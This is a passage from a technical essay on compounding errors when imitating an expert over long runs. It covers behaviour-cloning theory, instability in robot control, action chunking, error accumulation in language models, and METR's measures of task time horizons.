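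The Walker2d runs also show that one-step tests can be misleading. When the researchers trained with squared error instead of log loss, some policies with nearly the same error on held-out recordings earned very different rewards. The distance between whole runs still predicted the reward well.

In each experiment the expert was itself a neural network, and the imitator had the same design but started with new random weights. The policies it could learn therefore included the expert's. In the early failures, the imitator could not fully match its expert. A linear controller with 475 pixels as input cannot reproduce everything a human player does, and a player that sees only the screen cannot reproduce a planner that reads the game's memory.

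### When the expert is outside the set of policies

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied the case where no policy in Π matches the expert exactly. They cover *next-token prediction*, the training of language models to predict the next piece of text, as a special case of behaviour cloning. They compare the trained policy with the best policy in Π, the one whose whole runs are closest to the expert's. Log-loss training can produce a policy whose squared distance from the expert is larger than the best policy's by a factor proportional to H, until the distance reaches its maximum.

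An example shows how this can happen with unlimited data. An expert handles requests in batches of H. In 999 batches out of 1,000, the expert tosses a fair coin for each request. The remaining batch arrives in a red folder, and the expert accepts everything in it. Training has to choose between two imperfect policies:

- Policy A treats ordinary batches perfectly, but accepts only 10 per cent of the requests in a red folder.
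- Policy B treats red folders perfectly, but accepts 53 per cent of ordinary requests instead of 50.

Policy A is badly wrong on the rare batches, which adds about 0.0023 per request to its average log loss. Policy B is slightly wrong nearly all the time, but this adds only about 0.0018, so training to minimize log loss selects B at every horizon.

B's squared distance from the expert is about 4.5 times A's for batches of 10 requests and about 360 times A's for batches of 1,000. B's errors barely show on a single request, but over 1,000 requests they add up and change its overall behaviour. In an ordinary batch of that size, B accepts about 530 requests where the expert accepts about 500, and chance alone rarely moves the count by more than 32. A still behaves exactly like the expert in 99.9 per cent of batches.

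Rohatgi and colleagues show that better training could avoid this in principle. A method from statistics, the ρ-estimator, compares policies in pairs on whole runs and limits how much any single run can count. It gets within a constant factor of the best policy whatever the horizon H, but the search it requires is impractical for large models. They also prove that no method that scores one step at a time can avoid a factor of order H in the worst case. Their example uses a separate policy for every step and an expert very slightly outside the set of policies the method can choose from, so it does not show that typical training does as badly.

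Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no fast algorithm has a factor that grows much more slowly than a power of H, even for a simple class of language models. Learning in blocks of K steps can cut the factor to about H/K when there are only two symbols, but the computation required rises steeply with K.

A human expert almost certainly falls outside the set. Rohatgi and colleagues list the usual reasons: the expert has information the imitator lacks, the expert's choices depend on a longer history than the imitator can use, or the imitator has too little capacity. All three apply when a person's letters are the only record, so the horizon-free guarantee does not cover imitating that person.

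The weaker guarantee doesn't help much either. It multiplies the distance between the person and the *best available* imitator by a factor that grows with the horizon. Over 2,880 decisions, even the best imitator's runs would probably be easy to tell from the person's. The distance would already be near its maximum, so multiplying it by that factor would give an uninformative bound. Rohatgi and colleagues raise a similar doubt about language models and ask whether another measure of mismatch would be more useful.

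Asking the expert for corrections may matter more when the learner cannot copy the expert exactly, since it will certainly make some mistakes and has to find out which ones are serious. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) gives the example of robots whose senses or bodies differ from a human's. Such a robot may be unable to "walk on a tightrope" as well as the expert, so it may do better to practise in places the expert never needed to visit. The paper proves that, under a condition on the set of policies, some methods that learn by trial and error can still avoid compounding errors.

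### Exact agreement on most runs, or closeness on all of them

In these results, an imitator can stay faithful over a long run in two ways. It can agree with the expert at every step in nearly all runs, as in the counting argument. Mistakes then don't need to fade, because most runs contain none, but nothing limits the damage in the few runs that do. The imitator can instead make mistakes in every run and keep repairing them, as DAgger's kart did. This works only if the task allows mistakes to be repaired and the imitator has learned how to repair them.

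The two routes require very different levels of accuracy over a month of 2,880 decisions. On the first route, if the imitator disagrees with the person once in a thousand decisions, independently each time, only about 6 per cent of months will pass without a disagreement. For 90 per cent of months to pass without one, it could disagree only about once in 27,000 decisions. On the second route, one disagreement in a thousand means about three mistakes a month, which hardly affect the month's work if each does no more than one decision's worth of harm.

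If a person would not repeat their own decisions exactly, the first route can only mean that the imitator is as likely as the person to produce any given month of decisions. The second route depends on whether the person's habits, colleagues and unanswered letters bring a disrupted month back towards normal.

Exact agreement with the demonstrator also requires actions chosen from a fixed list, such as which button to press or which word to write. An imitator's steering angle or grip force will always be slightly off, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that these errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even in control systems that look harmless.

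## Robot control: exponential error even in stable systems

Max Simchowitz, Daniel Pfrommer and Ali Jadbabaie prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that small errors in a robot's commands can lead to error that grows exponentially with the length of the run. This can happen even if the effects of a disturbance, such as a wrong command, fade quickly both when the robot runs by itself and when the expert controls it. The result applies to smooth, deterministic imitators trained only on demonstrations.

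### Incremental stability

Let x_t be the machine's state at step t and u_t the action, so that the machine's rule is x_(t+1) = f(x_t, u_t). Now compare two runs, one with states x_t and actions u_t, the other with states x′_t and actions u′_t. The machine is *incrementally stable*, in the strong form used here, if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that any two runs obey

‖x_(t+1) − x′_(t+1)‖ ≤ Cρ^t ‖x_1 − x′_1‖ + Σ Cρ^(t−k) ‖u_k − u′_k‖, with k running from 1 to t.

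The effects of a different start and of each different action fade at the rate ρ. The constant C allows a disturbance to grow for a while before it fades.

If both runs start in the same state and their actions never differ by more than ε, the gap between them is at most Cε/(1 − ρ), however long the runs last. With C = 1, this is the error sum for the rule x → ax with a = ρ. With C = 2 and ρ = 0.9, an error of 0.001 in every action puts the machine at most 0.02 off course.

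An imitator's actions depend on the state, however, so its next error depends on where its earlier errors have taken it. To allow for this, we treat the machine and its controller as one system and ask whether that system is incrementally stable against small extra pushes. The answer is useful in different ways for the two controllers:

- If the machine is stable under the *imitator*, we can describe the expert's run as the imitator's run plus pushes. Each push is the difference between the two policies in a state that the expert visits. Training measures exactly these differences, so a small one-step error guarantees a small gap over the whole run.
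- If the machine is stable under the *expert*, the pushes are the differences in states that the imitator visits, which training does not measure.

In 2022, Pfrommer and colleagues found a way to use the expert's stability, and Simchowitz and colleagues restate their result. If the two policies differ by at most (1 − ρ)δ/C in every state within δ of the expert's path, the imitator stays within δ of that path for the whole run. The proof goes one step at a time. As long as the imitator has stayed within δ, each of its action errors has been at most (1 − ρ)δ/C, and errors of that size cannot put it more than δ away at the next step. With C = 2, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the policies must differ by at most 0.005 in every state within 0.1 of the path. Recordings of the path alone cannot show that they do, so Pfrommer's method also uses the derivatives of the expert's actions, much as derivative matching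 did for the Lorenz system.

The number of demonstrations an imitator needs depends partly on how stable the system is. *On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning* (Tu, Robey and colleagues, 2021) starts from the standard bound for systems without stability, which grows exponentially with the horizon H. If disturbances fade exponentially, the number of demonstrations needed for a given total error does not depend on the horizon. Some systems fall in between, such as the rule x → x − x³ near 0, because they pull states back ever more slowly. For such a system, if the one-step errors over a run add up to ℓ, with ℓ below 1, the bound on the sum of the gaps is proportional to H^(2/3) ℓ^(1/3). These guarantees require training to consider only stable imitators, and checking their stability requires knowing the machine's rule.

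Engineers can also build stability into the system. In *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* (2023), Adam Block and colleagues have the imitator choose small feedback controllers instead of actions, and they require stability only near the demonstrated path. Incremental stability is closely related to recoverability, the limit on how much harm one wrong action can do. *A Test-Function Approach to Incremental Stability* (2025) proves that incremental stability is equivalent to a condition on how regularly the total future reward varies with the state, which must hold for every possible choice of reward.

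### Two machines that look the same in the recordings

The proof of exponential error uses two possible machines, each with its own expert. The state has two numbers, p and q, and an action adds something to each. The rules below use the proof's usual value for its one free parameter.

| | Next p without action | Next q without action | Expert adds to p | Expert adds to q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 1.25p + 0.375q | 0.5q − 0.375p | −1.25p − 0.375q | 0.375p |
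| Machine 2 | −0.9375p + 0.375q | 0.5q | 0.9375p − 0.375q | nothing |

Each machine is stable on its own. On machine 1, p would grow by 25 per cent per step if q did not hold it back. A positive p pushes q down, and a negative q then pulls p down. If p starts at 1 and q at 0, p rises to about 1.6 after five steps, then falls to 0.03 by step fifty.

The two machines behave identically under their own experts, with p going to 0 in one step and q halving at every step. Suppose all the recordings near the resting point have p = 0. Both experts then add −0.375q to p and nothing to q, so even unlimited recordings of this kind cannot show which machine the imitator will have to control.

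Now suppose the imitator has copied this response to q and adds ap in response to p. Each step then multiplies p by 1.25 + a on machine 1 and by −0.9375 + a on machine 2. These factors are always 2.1875 apart, so at least one is outside the range from −1 to 1. The best compromise, with a at about −0.16, gives factors of about 1.09 and −1.09. If p starts at 0.001, its size reaches 1 after about 77 steps on either machine. If the imitator has guessed the wrong expert, the size of p more than doubles at every step and reaches 1 in nine steps.

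The instability comes from copying the expert accurately. The imitator adds −0.375q to p, which removes the link through which q held p back on machine 1. The expert can safely remove this link because it also corrects p directly. If the imitator did nothing, the link would remain and either machine would be stable.

The imitator moves p away from 0 in runs that start in a separate region. Half of the recorded runs start there, and the expert takes the machine exactly to its resting point in one step. The right action is a complicated function of the state, and the imitator can learn it only approximately. The machine therefore arrives with p slightly off 0, and no recording shows how to correct this.

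### What the theorem covers

Simchowitz and colleagues build a family of such problems in which training can bring the error on the expert's own states down to some small ε. They call a policy *simple* if it has no memory, its average action varies smoothly with the state, and any randomness is the same in every state. For every training method that produces simple policies, some machine in the family gives an error in the rollout of at least a constant times

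1.05^H ε,

until the error reaches a ceiling. The factor 1.05^H grows about 130-fold with every 100 steps. An imitator can avoid this growth by departing from the expert on the recorded states, but the departure itself then costs about as much as the ceiling.

The theorem restricts only the kind of policy that training produces, so it also applies to methods that know the reward. But it assumes that the imitator's designers don't know the machine's rule. If they did, they could rule out every policy that makes the machine unstable.

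The result is worse if only the expert keeps the machine steady. The error can then grow as 2^H over a horizon of H steps, for every method and every kind of policy, including policies with memory. The number of state dimensions required for this grows only with the logarithm of H, and about 70 are enough for a run of 2,880 steps.

Both theorems concern the worst case. They prove that stability under the expert is not a sufficient safeguard, but they don't establish how many real robots resemble these machines.

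### Doing nothing beat every learned policy

Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a slightly gentler version of machine 1, with four numbers in its state, and trained imitators on 8,192 demonstrations. The expert keeps one of the four numbers at zero, so they scored each policy by how far that number moved from zero.

Plain cloning, trained on squared error, did badly. As training went on, its error on held-out demonstrations fell while its error in rollouts rose. *Diffusion policies*, which produce an action by gradually refining random noise, did better. They improved further when they issued 4 or 8 actions at a time before reading the state again.

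In the long run, however, taking random actions and doing nothing both beat every learned policy. Their errors were larger at first but did not build up, because the machine is stable by itself.

This test favours inaction, because the expert's job is to bring the machine to rest and the machine comes to rest anyway. Inaction would fail at a task like assembling furniture. But the test shows that one-step accuracy can rank policies in the wrong order. Inaction copies the expert poorly at the first step but ends up closer to the expert than a careful copy does.

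### Policies with memory

A simpler machine shows why the theorem is limited to simple policies. Its state is one number, x, and each step takes x to either 1.1x + u or −1.1x + u. The imitator isn't given the sign. If it sets u = kx, each step multiplies x by k + 1.1 or k − 1.1, and at least one of these always has an absolute value greater than 1.

An imitator that alternates between adding 1.1x and subtracting 1.1x avoids this problem. One of the two responses brings x to exactly 0, where it stays, and if the wrong one comes first, it multiplies x by only 2.2. Choosing between the responses by coin toss also works in most runs, although x gets very large in a few. An imitator with memory can do better still by using the effect of its first action to determine the sign and responding correctly from then on.

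The main theorem therefore doesn't cover a language model, or any other imitator that can see its own recent history. It is less clear whether such an imitator would learn to use that history, because the demonstrations show an expert who already knows the machine and may contain no examples of anyone finding out how it works.

### Demonstrations that include small mistakes

Plain cloning can also succeed if the demonstrations vary enough. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error grows at most in proportion to H, even if the machine is unstable without the expert controlling it. Their proof requires the expert's states to spread out in every direction, with a density that changes gradually, and the policies to be smooth. A small average error over such states implies a small error throughout a tube around the expert's path, as Pfrommer's result requires. A skilled expert, like Pomerleau's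 driver, may never produce such varied data.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) create the variation on purpose in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. While the expert controls the machine, their method adds a small random push to each action before the machine carries it out, but records the action the expert intended. On the machines in the table, a single push to p would be enough to tell the two experts apart, because one responds by adding −1.25p and the other by adding 0.9375p.

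The pushes don't have to move the state equally in every direction. Both the pushes and an imitator's errors affect the machine through the actions sent to it, so the pushes move the state most in the directions where the errors would grow most. Those directions therefore get the most data.

The method also needs recordings without pushes. Because the machine is not linear, pushed runs drift away from the expert's normal path on average, and an imitator trained only on them learns that path less well. Zhang and colleagues prove that if half the runs are without pushes, the error over a whole run is at most proportional to H times the training error. The proof requires that the machine and the policies are smooth, that the pushes are not too large, and that the machine is stable when the expert controls it, though it need not be stable by itself.

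The researchers tested the method on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. It performed about as well as DAgger, although it collected all its data at once rather than in rounds. When they recorded the pushed actions instead of the intended ones, the results were catastrophic. Pomerleau's shifted camera images served a similar purpose, but in this method the expert supplies the corrections.

### Action chunking

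Many robot policies use *action chunking*, which means choosing several actions from one observation and carrying them out before observing again. Zhang and colleagues prove that this can prevent exponential error without any change to the demonstrations, provided the machine is stable by itself. The imitator cannot react to its own mistakes during a chunk, so their effects have time to shrink. If the chunks are long enough, the machine stays stable when the imitator controls it, and the error over a run is at most a constant times the training error, however long the run is.

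The necessary chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system, but a chunk can still be too short. On machine 1, the combined effect of a push to p on both p and q takes 19 steps to shrink below the size of the original push. A chunk of five actions would end when the disturbance was near its largest.

The proof also assumes that the imitator's chunks come from a policy that would be stable on some machine, real or imagined. This doesn't require an accurate model of the real machine, but training alone doesn't guarantee that the assumption holds.

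Zhang and colleagues found that chunking greatly improved success in a difficult simulated tool-hanging task. Predicting a long sequence of actions wasn't enough; the policy also had to carry out several of them before its next observation. They attribute the benefit to a low-level controller that keeps pulling the robot's hand towards its commanded position, which should make the robot stable without corrections from the policy. Chunking made performance much worse on HalfCheetah, which has no such controller.

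Newer experiments cast doubt on this explanation. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, added small errors to single actions in twelve simulated manipulation tasks and tracked the effects for up to 24 steps. In most states the errors did not clearly grow or shrink. Among the rest, growth was more common. At the median rate in human demonstrations, an error would grow by about 24 per cent over 24 steps when picking up a can, and by about 50 per cent when placing a square nut. Giving the policy a new observation at every step rarely turned growth into clear shrinkage.

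Growth over a short period does not disprove stability, because the constant C allows it. On machine 1, which is stable, a push to p is still almost twice its original size after eight steps. Goyal also found that most of the growth comes early, so short tests can overstate the growth. But in a chunk of eight actions, an error has only eight steps to shrink, so stability that takes much longer to appear helps little.

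Chunking may also help for other reasons. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested policies on 90 simulated tasks, with 50 human demonstrations of each. Policies that chose each action separately, but based it on an observation several steps old, did as well as chunked policies or better. People's actions were also easier to predict from what they had seen ten steps earlier than from what they saw at the time, which suggests that people act with a delay or from memory.

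Zeng and colleagues found that chunking stopped helping once a policy was given enough past observations, and that the best policies then took a new observation before every action. They suspect that Zhang's result on the tool task is due to a small training set, or to an expert that succeeded only about 70 per cent of the time. Stability may therefore explain why chunking can work in principle, though much of its benefit in practice is due to the expert's memory.

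### Exact agreement and near agreement

These results are compatible with the bounds for behaviour cloning with log loss, which can be independent of the horizon. Those bounds rely on exact agreement between the imitator and the expert, so the system has no error to amplify until their first disagreement.

With continuous actions, an imitator that always steers a ten-thousandth of a degree off disagrees with a deterministic expert at every step, so the earlier bounds allow the greatest possible loss. Simchowitz and colleagues show that more data does not solve this. Suppose the correct action is an unknown function of a number between 0 and 1, with a slope of at most 1. From n exact examples, an imitator can learn the function to within about 1/n, but in the worst case its chance of being exactly right at a new point is zero.

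Rounding the actions makes exact agreement possible again. Many robot systems divide the range of each action into bins, so that a network like those used for language can predict the next bin. The log-loss bounds then apply to the choice of bin, but the robot still receives a rounded action, and the rounding error can grow.

Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, give conditions that keep this growth modest. If the system is stable under the expert, and the probability of each rounded action changes gradually with the state, the extra cost is at most of order

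H√(log|Π|/n) + H²ε_q,

where Π is the set of policies that training chooses from, n is the number of demonstrations, and ε_q is the rounding error. The gradual change matters because it makes an imitator in a slightly wrong state very likely to choose the same rounded action as it would in the right one. More demonstrations reduce only the first term.

The rounding method also matters. Some systems learn a list of representative actions instead of using regular bins. Cao and Xie construct a stable machine on which such a list has a tiny average rounding error in the states the expert visits, but a system that uses the list still loses a fixed share of the possible reward, whatever the length of the run. With a learned list, a small change of state can cause a jump to a very different action. Regular bins prevent this if the expert's own actions vary smoothly.

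### Thought is partly discrete and partly graded

A person's thinking includes choices from a list, such as whether to accept a request or which word to use next, and choices of degree, such as how far to trust a colleague or how long to keep trying.

Choosing from a list can erase small errors. If a person would accept a request with probability 0.95 and the imitator with probability 0.93, both will usually accept, and the record is then the same as if the imitator had made no error. A language model whose whole state is the text so far has this protection at every word, but an imitator that keeps a running estimate of trust does not, because an error in the estimate passes directly into the next step.

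Even text is only partly protected, because tone varies by degree and builds up over many words. A letter can be slightly too curt even if the person being imitated might have chosen each of its words, and the reply may then be curt too.

The two machines are roughly like two kinds of supplier, one that gives way when it receives a firm letter and one that resists. Suppose a person knows which kind a supplier is and has always kept relations calm, so the records contain no quarrels. If an imitator without that knowledge starts a quarrel by sending a clumsy letter, the records contain no example of how to respond, and the response that would calm one kind of supplier would provoke the other.

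The ways of avoiding exponential error in robot control have counterparts in imitating a person, though nobody has tested them there. An imitator that can reread the exchange might notice that firmness is making things worse and try something else. Sticking to a plan for a week without reacting to each reply would help only if quarrels with this supplier die down by themselves. Records of months that went wrong would show how the person puts things right. The closest equivalent of noise injection would be to alter, with permission, a few of the person's letters before they go out and record how the person deals with the replies.

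## Language models carrying out long tasks

A language model picks its words from a fixed list, so the usual worry about its long runs is that it will eventually make an outright mistake. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, popularised this worry in 2023 with debate slides, one of which was headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An *autoregressive* model continues from its own output, as in any rollout.

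The argument is short. If each step is right with the same chance p, and the model never repairs a mistake, a run of n steps is right throughout with chance p^n. Setting p^n to one half and solving for n gives the length that the model reaches half the time:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

This is 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) draw a more hopeful conclusion from the formula. Raising per-step accuracy from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than one percentage point to a single-step score, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long. Short tests can therefore make fast progress look slow. Both conclusions assume that the chance of error stays constant and that the model never corrects itself.

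### Mistakes that the model can repair

Suppose a model that is on track goes wrong with a chance of 0.01 at each step, and a model that has gone wrong gets back on track with a chance of 0.2. If e_t is the chance of being in error after t steps, then

e_(t+1) = 0.01(1 − e_t) + 0.8e_t = 0.01 + 0.79e_t.

This is the error sum for the rule x → ax, with a = 0.79 and a new error of 0.01 at each step. As the run gets longer, the chance of being in error levels off at 0.01/(1 − 0.79), or about 4.8 per cent.

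| Steps | Chance of no mistake so far | Chance of being on track now |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 96% |
| 100 | 37% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 95% |

After 1,000 steps, a model has typically made nine or ten errors, and the chance of a run with no errors, p^n, is close to zero. But a user who wants a sound budget at the end doesn't need every step to be correct.

Some mistakes can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file. If one mistake in a hundred is like this, p^n applies only to those, and half of all runs get through about 7,000 steps without one.

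### How past errors affect later ones

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the chance of error stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, but one wrong addition shifts every later total by the same amount, as in the rule x → ax with a = 1.

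All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had a less than even chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake when it had to answer without writing out any reasoning. If p, the chance of getting a turn right, were constant, it would have to be about 0.955 to produce that result. The researchers also scored each addition separately, counting it as right if the model added correctly to its previous total, even when that total was wrong. This score fell as the run went on, so the chance of error was not constant.

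The decline could come from the growing length of the text or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. When the history had no errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect, so length alone hardly reduced their accuracy. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, and larger models were no more resistant to this than small ones.

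Language models that make mistakes early in a long task tend to make more, likely because they learned to continue text in the most probable way. A page of wrong totals is usually followed by another wrong total, and a better predictor picks up that pattern more readily.

The two-state example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the chance of a mistake is 0.01 plus an amount proportional to the share of wrong answers already in the history, and the repair chance stays at 0.2. If an entirely wrong history adds 0.1, the share of wrong answers settles at about 8 per cent, compared with 5 per cent when the history has no effect. If it adds 0.5, the share settles at about 61 per cent. Here mistakes cause new ones faster than the model repairs the old ones, much as a rule with a > 1 amplifies a gap.

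The effect disappeared in Qwen3's *thinking* models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting an ordinary model to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations, which they could not separate. The training may push models towards correct answers rather than continuing the pattern. Or the software may help by deleting the reasoning from earlier turns, so that the model reasons about each turn afresh.

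Deleting old turns also helped ordinary models, but only because the latest total contains everything the task needs. An imitated person would still need to remember older material, such as last week's letters. Asking models to check their earlier answers gave mixed results, since the checking used up the context window and sometimes introduced new arithmetic errors. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) also treat it as established that self-correction does not reliably improve reasoning without some outside check. The chance of repairing an error therefore depends partly on the surroundings, as it did for the car and the road.

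The best models of 2025 could add up many more numbers when they were allowed to reason. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in a single reply with at least 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the chance of error was the same for every addition, GPT-5 made one mistake in about 9,750 additions. These scores are now out of date, because several generations of models have followed.

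Sinha and colleagues also read records of failed runs on three benchmarks that are more realistic than adding numbers. They judged that between 20 and 48 per cent of the failures resembled this effect, with agents repeating an earlier mistake until the run collapsed, though they acknowledge that such judgements are subjective.

### Errors at a few decisive words

Another objection to p^n is that some words matter far more than others. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) divide a text of n tokens, or word pieces, into k *key* tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, and n − k others that grammar and context largely settle. With separate error rates for the two kinds, the chance of a correct text is about

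(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k).

The second factor stays close to 1 if e_non is tiny, so the result depends on how k grows with the length of the text. The table assumes one error per hundred key tokens and no errors on other tokens.

| Number of key tokens | Chance of success after 1,000 tokens | Length reached half the time |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.004% | 69 |
| 9 per cent of the text | 40% | 766 |
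| The square root of the length | 73% | about 4,800 |
| Never more than 50 | 61% | no limit |

Arbuzov and colleagues favour the last two rows, but their evidence fits the second row better. They cite a measurement that about 9 per cent of tokens in ordinary text depend noticeably on distant context, a share they describe as stable. A stable share means k grows in proportion to the text, so success still decays exponentially, though eleven times more slowly. They also cite a method that compresses a text's context by 99 per cent with little loss of accuracy, but the remaining 1 per cent also grows with the text. As the paper acknowledges, nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

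The distinction is still useful. If only 30 of a month's 2,880 decisions mattered, an imitator with a 1 per cent chance of getting each of those wrong would get all 30 right in 74 per cent of months. But an error at a key token can be harder to notice than a wrong sum. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that the model then continues in a way that fits the mistake, so the text stays fluent but is wrong.

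### Exposure bias and training on the model's own text

The gap between the states a language model is trained on and those it creates for itself has an older name, *exposure bias*. Arbuzov and colleagues credit a 2015 paper by Samy Bengio and others with formalising it. It arises because ordinary training, called *teacher forcing*, always gives the model the true text so far.

Bengio and his co-authors proposed *scheduled sampling*, which replaces some of the true words in the training text with the model's own guesses, and more of them as training proceeds. The target is still the next word of the original. Suppose the original reads "We accept your offer" and the model's guess for the second word is "regret". Scheduled sampling trains the model to write "your" next, where a person would more likely write "that". With DAgger, the expert would supply the next word after "We regret", but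 nobody can consult the people who wrote the billions of pages of training text.

In *on-policy* training, the model learns from answers it writes itself instead of from the original text. Each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and others proposed using reinforcement learning for this, also in 2015. Because the model's own mistakes appear in its training, it can learn to recover from them. In a variant called *on-policy distillation*, a stronger model acts as the expert and grades each word the weaker one writes, which is closer to DAgger.

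Reinforcement learning has since become a standard way to train models for long tasks. But its scores usually measure only whether the result was correct, while DAgger's labels record what the expert would have done.

### How long a task current models can finish

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced the usual measure of how long a task a model can complete in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR estimates how long a skilled person needs for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which a given model succeeds half the time. This length is the model's *time horizon*, and it is measured in human hours, not in the model's own steps. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a thousand separate one-hour problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share them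 out. On that view, a month of routine letters is many short tasks, and it would be a long task only if later letters depended on what came earlier, such as a letter on day thirty about a plan from day twelve.

Up to early 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months. In March 2026, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95 per cent interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newer results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, a horizon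 of 40 hours would reach the imitated month's 480 waking hours in about thirteen months.

The trend is more certain than the individual figures. Most of the human times in the new set of tasks are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent however the human times were treated, but that a systematic error in those times could lengthen or shorten every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

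METR's records can also be used to check p^n. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. If every minute of work carried the same risk of failure, it should have had mixed results on nearly all tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. With six attempts per task, METR's usual number, it would have passed every attempt or failed every attempt on only 3 to 7 per cent of these tasks. In fact it passed every attempt on about a third of them and failed every attempt on another third. So most of the variation came from which tasks the model could do at all, and much less came from an accumulation of random errors.

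Models can complete much longer tasks when they reason in writing. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 correctly answers half of the questions that take people about three minutes. Those questions come from different benchmarks than METR's, so the result is only loosely comparable with METR's hours. Chen and colleagues report that the same model also finishes longer tasks when the software around it has better tools for storing notes and recovering from failed actions. The model and this software complete a week's work together, and an imitated person would presumably need both.

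Most of METR's tasks have a result that a program can check, and models do worse on tasks that don't. Faisal describes a new METR task in which models had to design AI evaluations for METR to use, and its staff judged none of them good enough. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard for an employee.

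The investor Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared figures on the companies' own research work with horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores. For 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's, which Faisal gives as about nine minutes. Staff may give their agents some tasks that nobody could do, which would shorten the internal horizons. But we would expect a gap in this direction from the two-state example, because the repair chance drops when there is no failing test to show the model that it has gone wrong.

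### Correct work by a different route

All of this evidence concerns correct completion, the loosest of the four standards of fidelity. It shows that errors over a long run can be corrected, but it gives little reason to think the run resembles a person's, and some reason to think it doesn't. METR notes that when agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions, and that they often write in one go a program that a person would build up by trial and error. Passing a test also doesn't identify who did the work, since engineers with quite different habits can pass the same test.

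Training for success may make a model a worse imitator. Someone who got the last forty totals wrong will quite possibly get the next one wrong too, and so should their imitator. Sinha and colleagues treat a model's tendency to make more errors after earlier ones as a fault, which it is in accounting. They also remark that people usually improve with practice, but they did not give their task to any people, so we don't know what a faithful imitator would do after forty wrong totals.

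A faithful imitator must be as likely as the person to fix a mistake. Suppose that at each step the person has a 0.2 chance of noticing and fixing a mistake and the imitator has a 0.9 chance, while both have a 0.01 chance of making one. The person is then in error about 4.8 per cent of the time and the imitator 1.1 per cent. The imitator's work is better, but its long-run error rate doesn't match the person's, and colleagues who had learned to double-check the person's figures would find fewer mistakes. Researchers could measure the difference directly by planting the same errors in the person's working papers and the imitator's history, then counting how many steps each takes to notice them.

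Such a test is feasible for sums because anyone can redo the addition and recognise a wrong total. But nothing in a letter shows that the person being imitated would never have written it. An imitator trained to repair errors then has no definite correct state to return to, and its run may settle into attractors that come from the model rather than the person.

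## Language models in long conversations with themselves and each other

In a long conversation without a task, a model has no result to check, as it would when adding up numbers. Such conversations therefore show what the model tends to do on its own. Researchers have studied this by having models repeatedly rewrite their own text or talk to copies of themselves. Many of these runs settle into a recognisable pattern.

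The simplest pattern is repetition. In a post on "semiotic physics", Jan K describes a test in which ada, an early OpenAI model, produced a series of coin tosses. After four or five identical results in a row, the model kept giving the same result. A real coin that has landed tails five times in a row still has a one-half chance of landing tails on the next toss.

### Paraphrases that alternate between two versions

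Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. The models soon alternated between two versions rather than drifting steadily further from the original. In one run, a model called the US Senate's filibuster "a safeguard" in round seven, "a protection" in round eight and "a safeguard" again in round nine.

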